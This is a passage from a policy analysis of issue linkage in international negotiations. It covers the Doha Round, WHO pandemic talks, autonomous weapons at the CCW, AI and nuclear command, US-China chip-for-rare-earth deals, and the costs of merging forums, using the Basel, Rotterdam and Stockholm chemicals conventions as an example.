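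A blocked forum still takes up diplomats' time. The conference doesn't meet every day, but its 2023 sessions covered 24 weeks, going by the dates in a collection of documents from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Members also ran an informal working group on the four subjects for three years in a row. Mexico said it had produced "useless outcomes", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Disarmament Body Still Stalemated*.

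### The Doha Round

WTO members launched the Doha Round of trade talks in 2001 and made it a single undertaking, as they had the Uruguay Round. The WTO's *The Doha Round in brief* describes virtually every item as part of an indivisible package and states the rule as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Wolfe (2008) explains in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* that, under this rule, members would negotiate all the subjects at the same time, conclude them together, and bring the results into force together.

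Small delegations struggled to negotiate everything at once, so members agreed that, as far as possible, only one of the talks' seven negotiating groups should meet at a time. This helped the small delegations but made the schedule longer.

In 2005 ministers tied two of the largest subjects together by requiring a "comparably high level of ambition" in opening markets for farm products and industrial goods, but they gave no method for comparing the two. The chair of the industrial talks noted that each member insisted on judging the balance for itself. Services had a similar problem. One side thought progress on services depended on agriculture and the other thought the reverse, so each could reasonably wait for the other to move.

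By July 2008 the Doha package had 20 topics, according to a list that Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, gave to a House of Lords committee (UK Parliament's *Select Committee on European Union Minutes of Evidence* (2008)). Ministers met in Geneva from 21 to 29 July to settle the main terms on agriculture and industrial goods. Lamy said afterwards that they had agreed on 18 of the 20 topics. The talks broke down on the 19th topic, a safeguard that would allow higher tariffs when farm imports surged, as UN News reported in *Collapse of Doha round of global trade talks disappointing, says Ban* (2008). Some members wanted the safeguard to apply only after a large surge, and others after a smaller one.

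This is less surprising given that failure on any one topic could block the rest. If each of 20 topics had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36 per cent of the time. But Lamy's count of 18 may have been too hopeful. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues in *The WTO's Mini-Ministerial of July 2008* (2008) that members were nowhere close to agreement on many issues. It suspected that the real obstacle was cotton, on which the United States could not cut its subsidies. If members were that far apart, separating the topics would have saved fewer than 18 agreements.

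Writing a month before the collapse, Wolfe defended the single undertaking, noting that the separate talks members started on agriculture and services in 2000 "went nowhere". Some earlier deals on telecommunications, financial services and information technology had been made outside any round. Wolfe suggested that these had made Doha harder, because the governments that most wanted them no longer pressed for a wider bargain. By 2025 Wolfe and Ungphakorn called the single undertaking a possible "straitjacket" and part of the reason the round failed, though they still saw a role for it.

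The same rule had worked in the Uruguay Round, in which developing countries accepted rules on intellectual property in return for lower barriers to their textiles. One likely reason is that countries had more to lose by refusing then. The United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement for the new WTO, so a country that stayed out risked losing its rights in the two largest markets, whereas a country that refused the Doha package kept its existing rights. Many developing countries also resented the Uruguay Round because they felt they had accepted rules they barely understood and couldn't afford to apply, and they went into Doha determined not to do so again.

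Members gradually took the package apart. They dropped three subjects, including investment and competition policy, after ministers failed to agree in Cancún in 2003. From 2011 they concentrated on smaller results, which the Doha mandate allowed them to put into force early, as Third World Network points out. That led to the customs agreement. In Nairobi in 2015, ministers recorded that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandate and others did not, according to the African campaign group Fahamu.

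Negotiating subjects separately has helped only a little. About 70 WTO members agreed among themselves on rules for regulating services, but India blocked an investment agreement that about three quarters of the membership wanted to add to the organization's rules. In December 2024 India and Indonesia alone held up a text on fishing subsidies. Almost the only substantive question for ministers in Yaoundé was whether to extend a ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions, and they deadlocked on it. "Are we stuck? Yes. Are we frustrated? Yes," said Norway's ambassador in Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026). The consensus rule can therefore block agreement on a single issue almost as easily as on a package.

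### Health regulations and pathogen sharing

WHO members linked issues in two ways in their pandemic talks, with different results. At the end of May 2024, Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar who had served on the committee that reviewed the International Health Regulations, estimated that about 20 per cent of the amendments to the regulations were unresolved. He urged members to settle in principle what they had already agreed and keep working on the rest, Ravelo (2024) reports in *The holdouts on negotiating amendments to the IHR at WHA77*.

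Pakistan refused to adopt some provisions while those on equity were unresolved. The main dispute was over a new fund, which some poorer countries wanted and the United States and some European countries opposed. According to People's Health Movement's *IHR and Pandemic Treaty negotiations*, diplomats had said that members could not approve the amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) on their own, because the pandemic agreement also dealt with finance and the definition of a pandemic.

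Members approved the amendments two days after Ravelo's report, with commitments on equity and a mechanism to coordinate funding but no new fund. This seems to have been possible because members stopped making the amendments wait for the agreement and kept the equity provisions in the amendments, so poorer countries did not have to rely on a later promise.

They then did the opposite with the Pandemic Agreement by making its ratification wait for the PABS annex. This adds to the delay because it also holds up parts of the agreement that have little to do with pathogens.

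However, countries would probably have agreed to share pathogens only in exchange for benefits. Otherwise, a country that discovered a dangerous virus would take on a legal duty and get nothing definite in return. WHO members had already made such an exchange work for pandemic influenza. After Indonesia refused to share virus samples, they negotiated a framework, adopted in 2011, under which manufacturers that receive the viruses sign contracts to provide vaccines, medicines or other benefits.

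Enforcement is the hard part of extending this to other pathogens. African countries want legally binding contracts between WHO and manufacturers. The EU warns that the system must not deter research or keep companies from joining, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'*. Both have a case, because countries can't rely on a promise of vaccines without a contract, but contracts do little if no company signs them. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) proposes that countries' duties begin only once a minimum number of manufacturers have joined. Countries would then not have to meet their obligations before companies commit, but an outbreak might begin before enough companies had signed.

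Members could have let governments ratify the rest of the agreement while talks on the annex continued. That would have saved time, but developing countries would have lost their main leverage over the part they cared about most. The link between access and benefits therefore seems necessary, but members chose to make the whole agreement wait, which gave poorer countries some security and caused delay.

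### Conditions for successful linkage

These cases suggest five conditions that make a link more likely to help. The cases are few and their results are already known, so the conditions are a rough guide, and it isn't possible to tell from them which matters most.

| Condition | Disarmament plan, 2009 | Doha Round | Health regulations, 2024 | Influenza framework, 2011 | PABS annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
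| Few issues | Four | Twenty | A few left open | Two main ones | Two main ones, many technical parts |
| Opposite priorities | Not for Pakistan | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Same parties on both issues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with manufacturers | Manufacturers not yet bound |
| Enforceable exchange | No | Yes, through trade rulings | Weak | Yes, contracts | In dispute |
| Early partial agreement | No | Allowed, used late | Yes | Not needed | Not for the agreement |
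| Result | No treaty | No package | Adopted | Adopted | Due in May 2027 |

Linking fewer issues means fewer possible vetoes and fewer interactions to check. But a short list does not guarantee agreement, as the disarmament talks show with their four subjects. Each side also needs to care most about something the other can give up with little loss. If a package offers its strongest opponent nothing, linking issues only gives that opponent more to block.

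The parties to a linked deal should be able to deliver on both issues. Richard Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports between 1969 and 1972 by tying the limits to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Both governments controlled what they were offering. Musgrave points out that Nixon refused to make a similar link with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, despite having similar leverage, so a government that can link issues may still prefer to keep them apart. In the talks on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), governments are promising vaccines that companies own, so the contracts with those companies matter a great deal.

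Enforcement can weaken after a deal is signed. The WTO's system for settling disputes was a main reason to trust promises made there, but its appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that can't rule. This makes new trade promises, and any package that depends on them, less credible.

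Agreeing early on part of a package protects that part from disputes over other parts, as it did with the health regulations. But governments that get what they want early have less reason to help finish the rest. India raised a similar concern in 2014, when the customs text was ready to become binding and it feared that the food-stocks question would be left unresolved. An early deal is safer if it gives each side something it wants and puts both halves into force at the same time.

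## What has happened when AI entered arms-control, health and climate talks?

The conditions for successful linkage are drawn mostly from talks on trade, disarmament and health that did not involve AI. Governments have since brought AI into several older negotiations, which allows a more direct test of whether adding it leads to an agreement, delays the host talks, or brings in governments, people or money that would otherwise have stayed away. So far, adding AI has mostly led to weak or voluntary texts. There is little sign that it has delayed other business, and the countries with the most advanced weapons have conceded almost nothing.

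### Autonomous weapons before the review conference

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person making each decision. Governments began discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014 and set up a group of government experts in 2016. The CCW seemed a suitable forum because members can add protocols on particular weapons to it. They have adopted five, but none since the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war.

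In 2023 members told the experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations (2025) record of the mandate. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. The experts' running draft, the "rolling text", called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and attack targets, ThePrint reported. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from this draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

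The CCW was in poor shape by then. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meets under shortened format* reports that members cut their November 2025 annual meeting from three days to one. The president, a Ugandan diplomat, had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The CCW could barely hold its annual meeting, and it had problems that AI didn't cause, although autonomous weapons were its most disputed subject.

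Guterres had asked governments to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, said that they would realistically miss that deadline. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Also on 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian objections had made diplomats doubt that they would agree on international rules. According to Løvold, the group reached consensus by weakening the text.

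The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Most other governments disagreed. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee to call on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine countries abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A year earlier, 156 states had backed a milder resolution that mentioned only "future negotiation".

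### What a negotiation would have cost

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The expert group had met for ten days in 2026.

With half a day of preparation and reporting for each day in the room, one seat would have taken the following number of delegate-days.

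| Timetable | Delegate-days in 2027 | Delegate-days in 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days a year, as in 2026 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Schialer's proposal | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| The seven countries' proposal | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

The faster plan would have required fewer delegate-days from a small mission overall but more in its busiest year, when governments also hope to finish the PABS annex. Both plans assume that negotiators finish on time. Every extra year at Schialer's pace would add 22.5 delegate-days, so a missed deadline can add more than the difference between the two plans.

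### The review conference of November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, in a dispute over whether and when the EU, an observer, could speak, Arete News reported. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported the day before that diplomats expected the objection and that it could delay the main discussion by a day or more. Russia could have raised the same objection at a conference on landmines, and it probably had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with AI. But the objection also suited Russia because it wanted no negotiations on autonomous weapons.

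Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. If all of them were CCW members, they made up about 77 per cent of the 128 parties, enough to win a two-thirds vote. Pakistan warned that the CCW's credibility depended on this decision. It was now frustrated by the consensus rule, which it had used for years in the Conference on Disarmament to block talks on fissile material.

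In Løvold's account, the majority started with a mandate to negotiate a protocol and gave up parts of it until Russia stopped objecting.

| When | Main wording |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol, to be completed by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
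| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first presumed to be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

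Delegates told each other in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If that was true, more time in Geneva would not have helped, because the officials who could decide weren't there. The claim may also have been a tactic, since a diplomat who says they can't compromise puts pressure on everyone else.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and calls the result a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but said the glass might be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both views have some basis. Under the old mandate members worked on elements of an instrument, and under the new one they are to work on the instrument itself, with a date attached. They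 could still turn it into a binding protocol, but any member can block that, and the new mandate doesn't commit anyone to prohibit anything.

Talks on autonomous weapons therefore produced an agreement to keep working. They displaced little other CCW business, because members had added no protocol for 23 years and AI was the main reason outsiders were interested in the conference. The subject also attracted new advocates, including Pope Leo XIV and the machine-learning researcher Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. These advocates made blocking a treaty more politically damaging, but not enough to change the position of Russia or the United States.

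Negotiators also had little to offer those two countries in exchange. Adding a second subject on which Russia stood to gain might have saved the stronger text, but the conference dealt only with conventional weapons, and every concession to Russia weakened the rules.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments made faster progress on the narrower question of whether AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision, the first time the two countries had said so together. China had suspended arms-control talks with the United States four months earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, but the two leaders could still agree on this nuclear issue.

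The agreement was easy to reach partly because it required little. The 2022 US nuclear review had already set out a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader offered a way to check compliance or limited the use of AI elsewhere in the chain of command.

In that chain, nuclear command, control and communications systems detect a possible attack, warn commanders, help them compare options and transmit their orders. Suppose an AI model that combines radar and satellite data produces a false warning of incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president still makes the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, but if nobody has time to question the warning, human control of that decision may not prevent a disaster.

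The UN General Assembly tried to cover the earlier steps in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico led. Members demanded human control and oversight of the command systems themselves, including those that use AI, for technical reasons such as false outputs, hacking, biased training data and people's tendency to trust automated advice. They also urged nuclear-armed countries to publish policies confirming that such systems would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own.

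| Text | What humans must control | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both presidents |
| France and Britain, existing policy | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Both governments |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | All command, control and communications systems | 118 countries |

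The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China is not on that list, so it must have abstained, because every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

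France and Britain thus opposed a resolution that quoted their own policy with approval. They may have disliked receiving a demand from countries without nuclear weapons, its wide scope, or the invitation to explain their systems in public, but they can hardly have objected to human control itself. RSIS argues that the resolution was still useful because it gave governments a place to keep discussing the subject.

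The resolution didn't visibly delay other disarmament work, and it gave countries without nuclear weapons a say in a question that the nuclear powers had handled themselves. The General Assembly had begun to discuss military AI only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Before that, smaller groups of countries discussed it outside the UN. But members also added the subject to the following year's already long agenda. The item might take each mission a few delegate-days a year, and the governments whose systems it concerns can ignore the result.

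### The same idea at the NPT conference

Supporters took the idea to the NPT review conference in New York in April and May 2026, where decisions needed consensus. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, supported some form of language on human control, as did Switzerland and South Korea. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes this support as unusually broad. Russia called the language unnecessary, and InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed it in earlier drafts.

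*One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) compares the drafts. The third draft called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. The fourth, which the conference president circulated on 21 May, the day before the conference was due to end, mentioned only discussions of the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies".

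Sethi and Samudra, writing for a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. This is possible but hard to establish from a deletion. The president was cutting the text from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, and he also removed all references to New START and a paragraph on nuclear sites in Ukraine. A simpler explanation is that he dropped whatever any nuclear power objected to. The theory would be more convincing if Russia had offered to accept the language in return for something, but none of these accounts describes such an offer.

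The conference failed mainly over Iran, even after the AI language was dropped, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The AI language didn't cause the failure, since it was gone before the last day, but drafting, debating and deleting it took some time. The United Nations' closing report, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, still listed AI among the threats facing the world.

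Within six months, roughly the same proposal therefore won 118 votes in one forum and disappeared in another. Governments' views had probably changed little. Supporters could outvote the nuclear powers in the Assembly but needed their consent at the NPT conference. Guterres raised the subject again on 24 November 2026 in the Security Council, where five nuclear powers hold vetoes. He said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

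### Checking the ban on biological weapons

The most ambitious proposal linking AI to biological arms control came from the United States, which had long resisted international inspections. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the country would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He hoped that the UN would play a constructive part but gave no design, budget or timetable.

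The proposal concerned the convention's oldest weakness, the lack of a system for checking compliance. Members spent six years, from 1995 to 2001, negotiating a protocol with declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. Compliance is harder to check than with nuclear weapons, because a laboratory can use the same fermenters, strains and staff to make a vaccine or a weapon.

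AI could help with part of this by searching scientific papers, shipping records, equipment purchases and satellite images for patterns that don't fit a laboratory's stated purpose. However, violations are rare, so even an accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. To use invented numbers, if ten of 10,000 relevant laboratories were secretly working on weapons, a system that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would flag nine guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones.

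Inspectors would then have to visit all 109, but the convention has none, and its support unit in Geneva has about four staff. Governments would also need to agree on who trains the model, which data it uses and what happens after an alarm. A government that distrusts the United States is unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model, and a model that every member can examine would be easier for a violator to fool. AI might make inspections cheaper by showing where to look, but members would still have to agree on much of what they failed to agree on in 2001.

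More than a year after Trump's speech, members had not agreed on any such system. The working group on strengthening the convention was already discussing verification, so the idea needed no new forum, and the group had been moving slowly since well before the speech. An American president's public support for verification could help politically if officials turn the speech into a text that other governments can negotiate.

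### AI and the pandemic talks

The main disputes in the pandemic talks have been over notification, contracts and access to vaccines, not AI. But AI does affect what governments are negotiating over, because companies can use genetic sequences to train models that help design vaccines and drugs.

Suppose a company trains a model on sequences from 40 countries and uses it to design a vaccine against a new virus. The permanent identifiers that PABS negotiators have discussed could record which sequences the company downloaded, but couldn't easily show how much each one contributed to the vaccine. A rule that required benefits for each sequence used would therefore cause repeated disputes. Requiring companies to promise benefits when they first get access to the database would avoid this problem, because the benefits wouldn't depend on how they used the data.

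This link could affect the wording of the annex without a separate discussion of AI. Negotiators would need someone who understands how companies train such models, and a delegation with one health official may not have such an expert. A wider debate about AI and biosecurity in the same talks would take more time, since members have already missed one deadline over a narrower set of questions.

### AI at the climate conferences

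AI has a small place in climate negotiators' formal decisions and a much larger one in the activity around the talks. At COP28 in 2023, governments asked the UNFCCC's two technology bodies to carry out an initiative on AI for climate action, with special attention to what developing countries need to use it. The request was part of a routine decision on the two bodies' yearly report, so no delegation had to follow a new negotiation.

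At COP29 in Baku in 2024, the host, Azerbaijan, held a day on digital technology and issued a Declaration on Green Digital Action. Dozens of governments and many companies endorsed the declaration, which supports both using digital technology to cut emissions and reducing the technology sector's own emissions. It is voluntary, and Azerbaijan wrote it outside the formal negotiations, so no party could veto it. At COP30 in Belém in 2025, organisers announced an AI Climate Institute to train people in developing countries.

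These projects brought technology companies, the ITU and digital ministries to the conferences. They took little of negotiators' time, but they did use pavilions, officials and publicity. A delegation of three that sends someone to an AI event for two hours loses a quarter of that person's working day, and may send them because a minister is speaking. In the formal talks at COP31, the Antalya Pact failed because of disputes over fossil fuels, trade and money.

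Data centres' energy use may not need its own place in the climate talks, because countries already report emissions from the fuel burned on their territory, including at the power stations that supply data centres. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If gas plants supply all of it at about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they add about 350,000 tonnes to the host country's total. A country with a fixed national limit must then cut the same amount elsewhere or miss its target.

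A separate agreement on AI would add most where national climate targets are loose, because AI's extra emissions would not breach them. It could also help where a country hosts data centres mainly for users abroad, since the data centres' emissions are counted as the host's. But the same governments that argue over national targets would have to negotiate it by consensus. Guterres has tended to raise the issue outside the climate talks. At the AI Dialogue in July 2026 he called for renewable power, and in November he told the Security Council that data centres' demand for energy and water was already inflaming tensions between countries.

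### AI as a bargaining chip between the United States and China

In these cases governments discussed AI because it changes a risk they were already dealing with. The United States and China have also bargained over AI technology to get something unrelated. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales to China of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The same month, China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets, which manufacturers need for cars and weapons. In July the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the deal on magnets.

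Trump and Xi went further when they met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. For one year, China suspended new rare-earth controls and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of companies already subject to them. The trade met several of the conditions for successful linkage because it had only two parties, each controlled what it offered, and either could retaliate at once if the other broke the deal.

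The H20 part of the bargain was worth less than it first appeared, because Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. The deal also did nothing to make AI safer. American officials had justified the controls on national security grounds, and by trading them for magnets they suggested that the controls were negotiable. If governments later want to limit chip sales to countries outside an AI agreement, those countries may expect to bargain their way out.

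China also linked issues tactically when it suspended arms-control talks in 2024, but that link stopped a negotiation. Neither side gained a concession on nuclear weapons or Taiwan.

### Comparing the results

| Case | Agreement | Delay to the host talks | New parties or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons in the CCW | To "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | Little that AI clearly caused | Campaigners and public interest |
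| Biden and Xi on nuclear use | One shared principle | None | A subject to discuss while arms-control talks were suspended |
| General Assembly on nuclear command | Resolution, without the nuclear powers | None visible | A voice for countries without nuclear weapons |
| NPT conference | None; AI language dropped | Slight | None visible |
| Biological-weapons verification | None so far | None visible | American political support, no stated budget |
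| Climate conferences | A small formal mandate and voluntary declarations | Little | Technology companies and digital ministries |
| AI chips and rare earths | A one-year trade truce | Not applicable | None for AI safety |

Substantive links have lasted better than the chip trades. Supporters of human control moved from the General Assembly to the NPT conference, and the Secretary-General then took the subject to the Security Council, because AI affects nuclear risk whatever happens in one forum. The trade truce, by contrast, runs for a year at a time. But a substantive link doesn't give a government a reason to agree if it accepts the risk or benefits from it. Russia and the United States didn't want binding rules partly because they already knew that AI matters to weapons.

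Tactical links can give such a government a reason to agree, as the rare-earth deal did, but AI is then only one of the things being traded. The closest thing to combining tactical and substantive links would be a deal in which a powerful government accepts limits on AI in return for something else it values. For example, the United States might ease some chip controls and accept inspections of its largest AI data centres if China accepted similar inspections. Each side could withdraw its half of the deal if the other refused to let inspectors in. This would be much harder than swapping chips for magnets, because the inspectors would be looking at some of the most valuable commercial and military secrets in both countries.

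## Would a separate AI process or a shared one cost less?

A deal between the United States and China on inspecting data centres would need a forum, and so would any wider agreement on AI. Governments have five main options:

- open a separate treaty process on AI
- add AI to existing treaties, as CCW members have done with autonomous weapons
- write one framework that covers AI and other global risks
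- work in small groups of willing states, as the signatories of the Paris Call did
- keep AI talks separate but hold them next to other meetings, or share staff and evidence with them

Sharing a venue is probably the cheapest option that still gives every small state a seat. The saving is modest, though, and a determined government could still block a text.

### What each design would cost a small mission

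The estimates below show what one seat would cost a country in a year. They are illustrations and rest on these assumptions:

- Governments need 20 days a year to negotiate on AI, in four sessions. Each day in the room takes another half a day of preparation and reporting.
- A new process needs one extra day per session for elections, budgets and procedure. Meetings held back to back save half of that.
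- If four existing treaty bodies take up AI, each spends two days on the same definitions and evidence, which a single process would cover once.
- A joint framework on AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons needs four extra days for each of the six pairs of risks.
- A small group needs half as many days and sessions as a process open to everyone.
- A delegate from the capital loses two days to travel for each session, unless they were already going to the host meeting or the one next door.

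| Design | Days in the room | Delegate-days, Geneva mission | Delegate-days, from the capital | Small states | Risk of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI treaty process | 24 | 36 | 44 | All can attend | High under a consensus rule, lower with voting |
| AI added to four existing treaties | 26 | 39 | 39 | Only members of each treaty | Same as in the host treaty |
| One framework for four risks | 48 | 72 | 80 | All can attend, few can keep up | Highest |
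| Small group of willing states | 12 | 18 | 22 | Mostly absent | Low among members |
| Separate talks held back to back | 22 | 33 | 33 | All can attend, with fewer trips | Same as for a separate treaty |

The ranking could easily change under different assumptions. The small group appears to take the fewest delegate-days, but a country that joined two such groups would spend 36, as many as on one process open to everyone. Adding AI to existing treaties would take fewer delegate-days than a separate process if each body spent one day on the basics instead of two, but it would take 47 if the ministry had to send an AI specialist to all four bodies.

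The joint framework comes last because the estimate assumes that climate, pandemic and nuclear talks would carry on as before. The framework would match the separate process if it let governments cancel 24 days of meetings elsewhere.

Holding meetings back to back saves a Geneva mission only three delegate-days a year, but saves 11 for a country that sends people from its capital. The number of years matters more. For the Geneva mission, a separate process that finished in two years would take 72 delegate-days, while back-to-back talks that needed a third year would take 99.

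A mission of three could staff any of these designs over a year and would be short-staffed only in crowded weeks, as in the November 2026 example. If an AI session and another conference ran at the same time for two weeks, filling one seat in each would take all of the mission's time, compared with half if one conference followed the other.

### The chemicals conventions

The fullest record of shared meetings comes from three treaties on chemicals and waste. The Basel Convention controls trade in hazardous waste. The Rotterdam Convention makes exporters of certain dangerous chemicals inform importing countries and respect their import decisions. The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts pollutants that persist in the environment.

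Governments took eight years to join up the work. All three secretariats were in Geneva by 2005. In 2006 Switzerland, Norway and Senegal proposed a single head for all three, but other members did not accept the proposal, according to IISD. Members instead set up a working group of 45 government representatives, which met three times. In February 2010 the three conferences met simultaneously in Bali and approved a plan (Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds, 2026, *Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process*).

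The plan merged the treaties' administration but kept the treaties separate. One executive secretary took over in 2011, and a single secretariat followed in 2012, with shared staff for legal advice, computing, publicity, finance and fundraising. Members also aligned the budget cycles and audits, according to BRS Conventions' *History of the Synergies Process*. Each conference still makes its own decisions, and the part of the Rotterdam secretariat based in Rome stayed outside the merger. Since 2013 the three conferences have met in one stretch of about two weeks, with joint sessions on budgets and other common business.

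The secretariat estimated that these changes would save between $2.28 million and $2.55 million in 2012 and 2013. The joint conferences seem to account for more than half of that. The rest came from measures such as cutting two senior posts, giving up a floor of offices and travelling less. Risby and Amador (2013) assessed the merger for two UN agencies in *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"*. They could not check the figure because the secretariat gave them no baseline. Some members objected that the new structure added four senior posts. Others said the conferences could have used rooms in Rome for free.

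The merger also delayed services to governments, and secretariat staff spent more time on administration during the restructuring. In a survey of developing countries and former communist economies, 27 per cent of respondents reported a lighter administrative burden and another 27 per cent a slightly lighter one. Risby and Amador found no evidence that countries were carrying out the treaties more efficiently, but they were working in 2012, only months after the merger and before the first joint conferences.

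In a second review, the consultancy Moore Stephens interviewed 100 people in 2016, collected about 150 survey responses and made 40 recommendations, according to BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements*. Boljkovac and colleagues say it found clear organisational benefits, but that the gains were incremental and managerial rather than transformative. They want to extend the model to biodiversity treaties, so they had little reason to play down its success. They also believe that small delegations gained most, because these delegations no longer have to prepare for several similar meetings, but they give no figures.

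It is hard to tell whether the joint format helped members agree. IISD counted over 40 decisions from the first joint round in 2013, while BRS Conventions' *Chemicals and Waste MEAs Cross Synergies Milestones* counted more than 50 substantive ones. IISD (2017) counted over 60 from the 2017 round. Many of these decisions were routine, and the counts don't show what separate conferences would have done. Governments failed in 2013 and again in 2017 to agree on one of the hardest subjects, how to deal with members that break the Rotterdam and Stockholm rules. Rotterdam members settled it in 2019 by voting, which suggests that the decision rule mattered more than whether the conferences were held jointly.

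In the 2025 round, members had planned to finish the Stockholm business in the first week, but they reopened the definition of a group of industrial chemicals used mainly in PVC. Talks ran well into the second week, after many delegations' specialists had gone home, and only a few of the remaining delegates understood the technical details. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) also records that one working group met for more than 30 hours. That is about five full days of official meeting time, so a country with one delegate would have had to miss half the conference to follow it.

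The conferences also often end late at night. In 2025, the presidents closed all three between 11:55 p.m. and 12:02 a.m. on the last night. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the president closed the 2013 Stockholm conference at 11:50 p.m. When several treaties share one deadline, an overrun on one takes time from the others.

In the same fortnight, members of the Stockholm Convention agreed to phase out chlorpyrifos, a widely used pesticide, with some exemptions. Days later, Rotterdam members failed to add it to the list of chemicals on which exporters must share information, which would have been a much weaker measure. A Rotterdam listing needs consensus, and a few countries objected. Holding the meetings in the same building, with the same secretariat and many of the same governments, did not prevent this. But because the conventions are separate, the objectors could not hold up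 the Stockholm decision by refusing to agree under Rotterdam.

AI talks would be harder to merge than the chemicals conventions were. Those treaties had overlapping subjects, similar members and offices in one city. Boljkovac and colleagues acknowledge that the biodiversity treaties would be harder to merge because their main secretariats are in Montreal, Geneva and Bonn, although they consider location secondary. Talks on AI, pathogens and warheads involve different ministries as well as different offices.

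### The AI Dialogue and its neighbours

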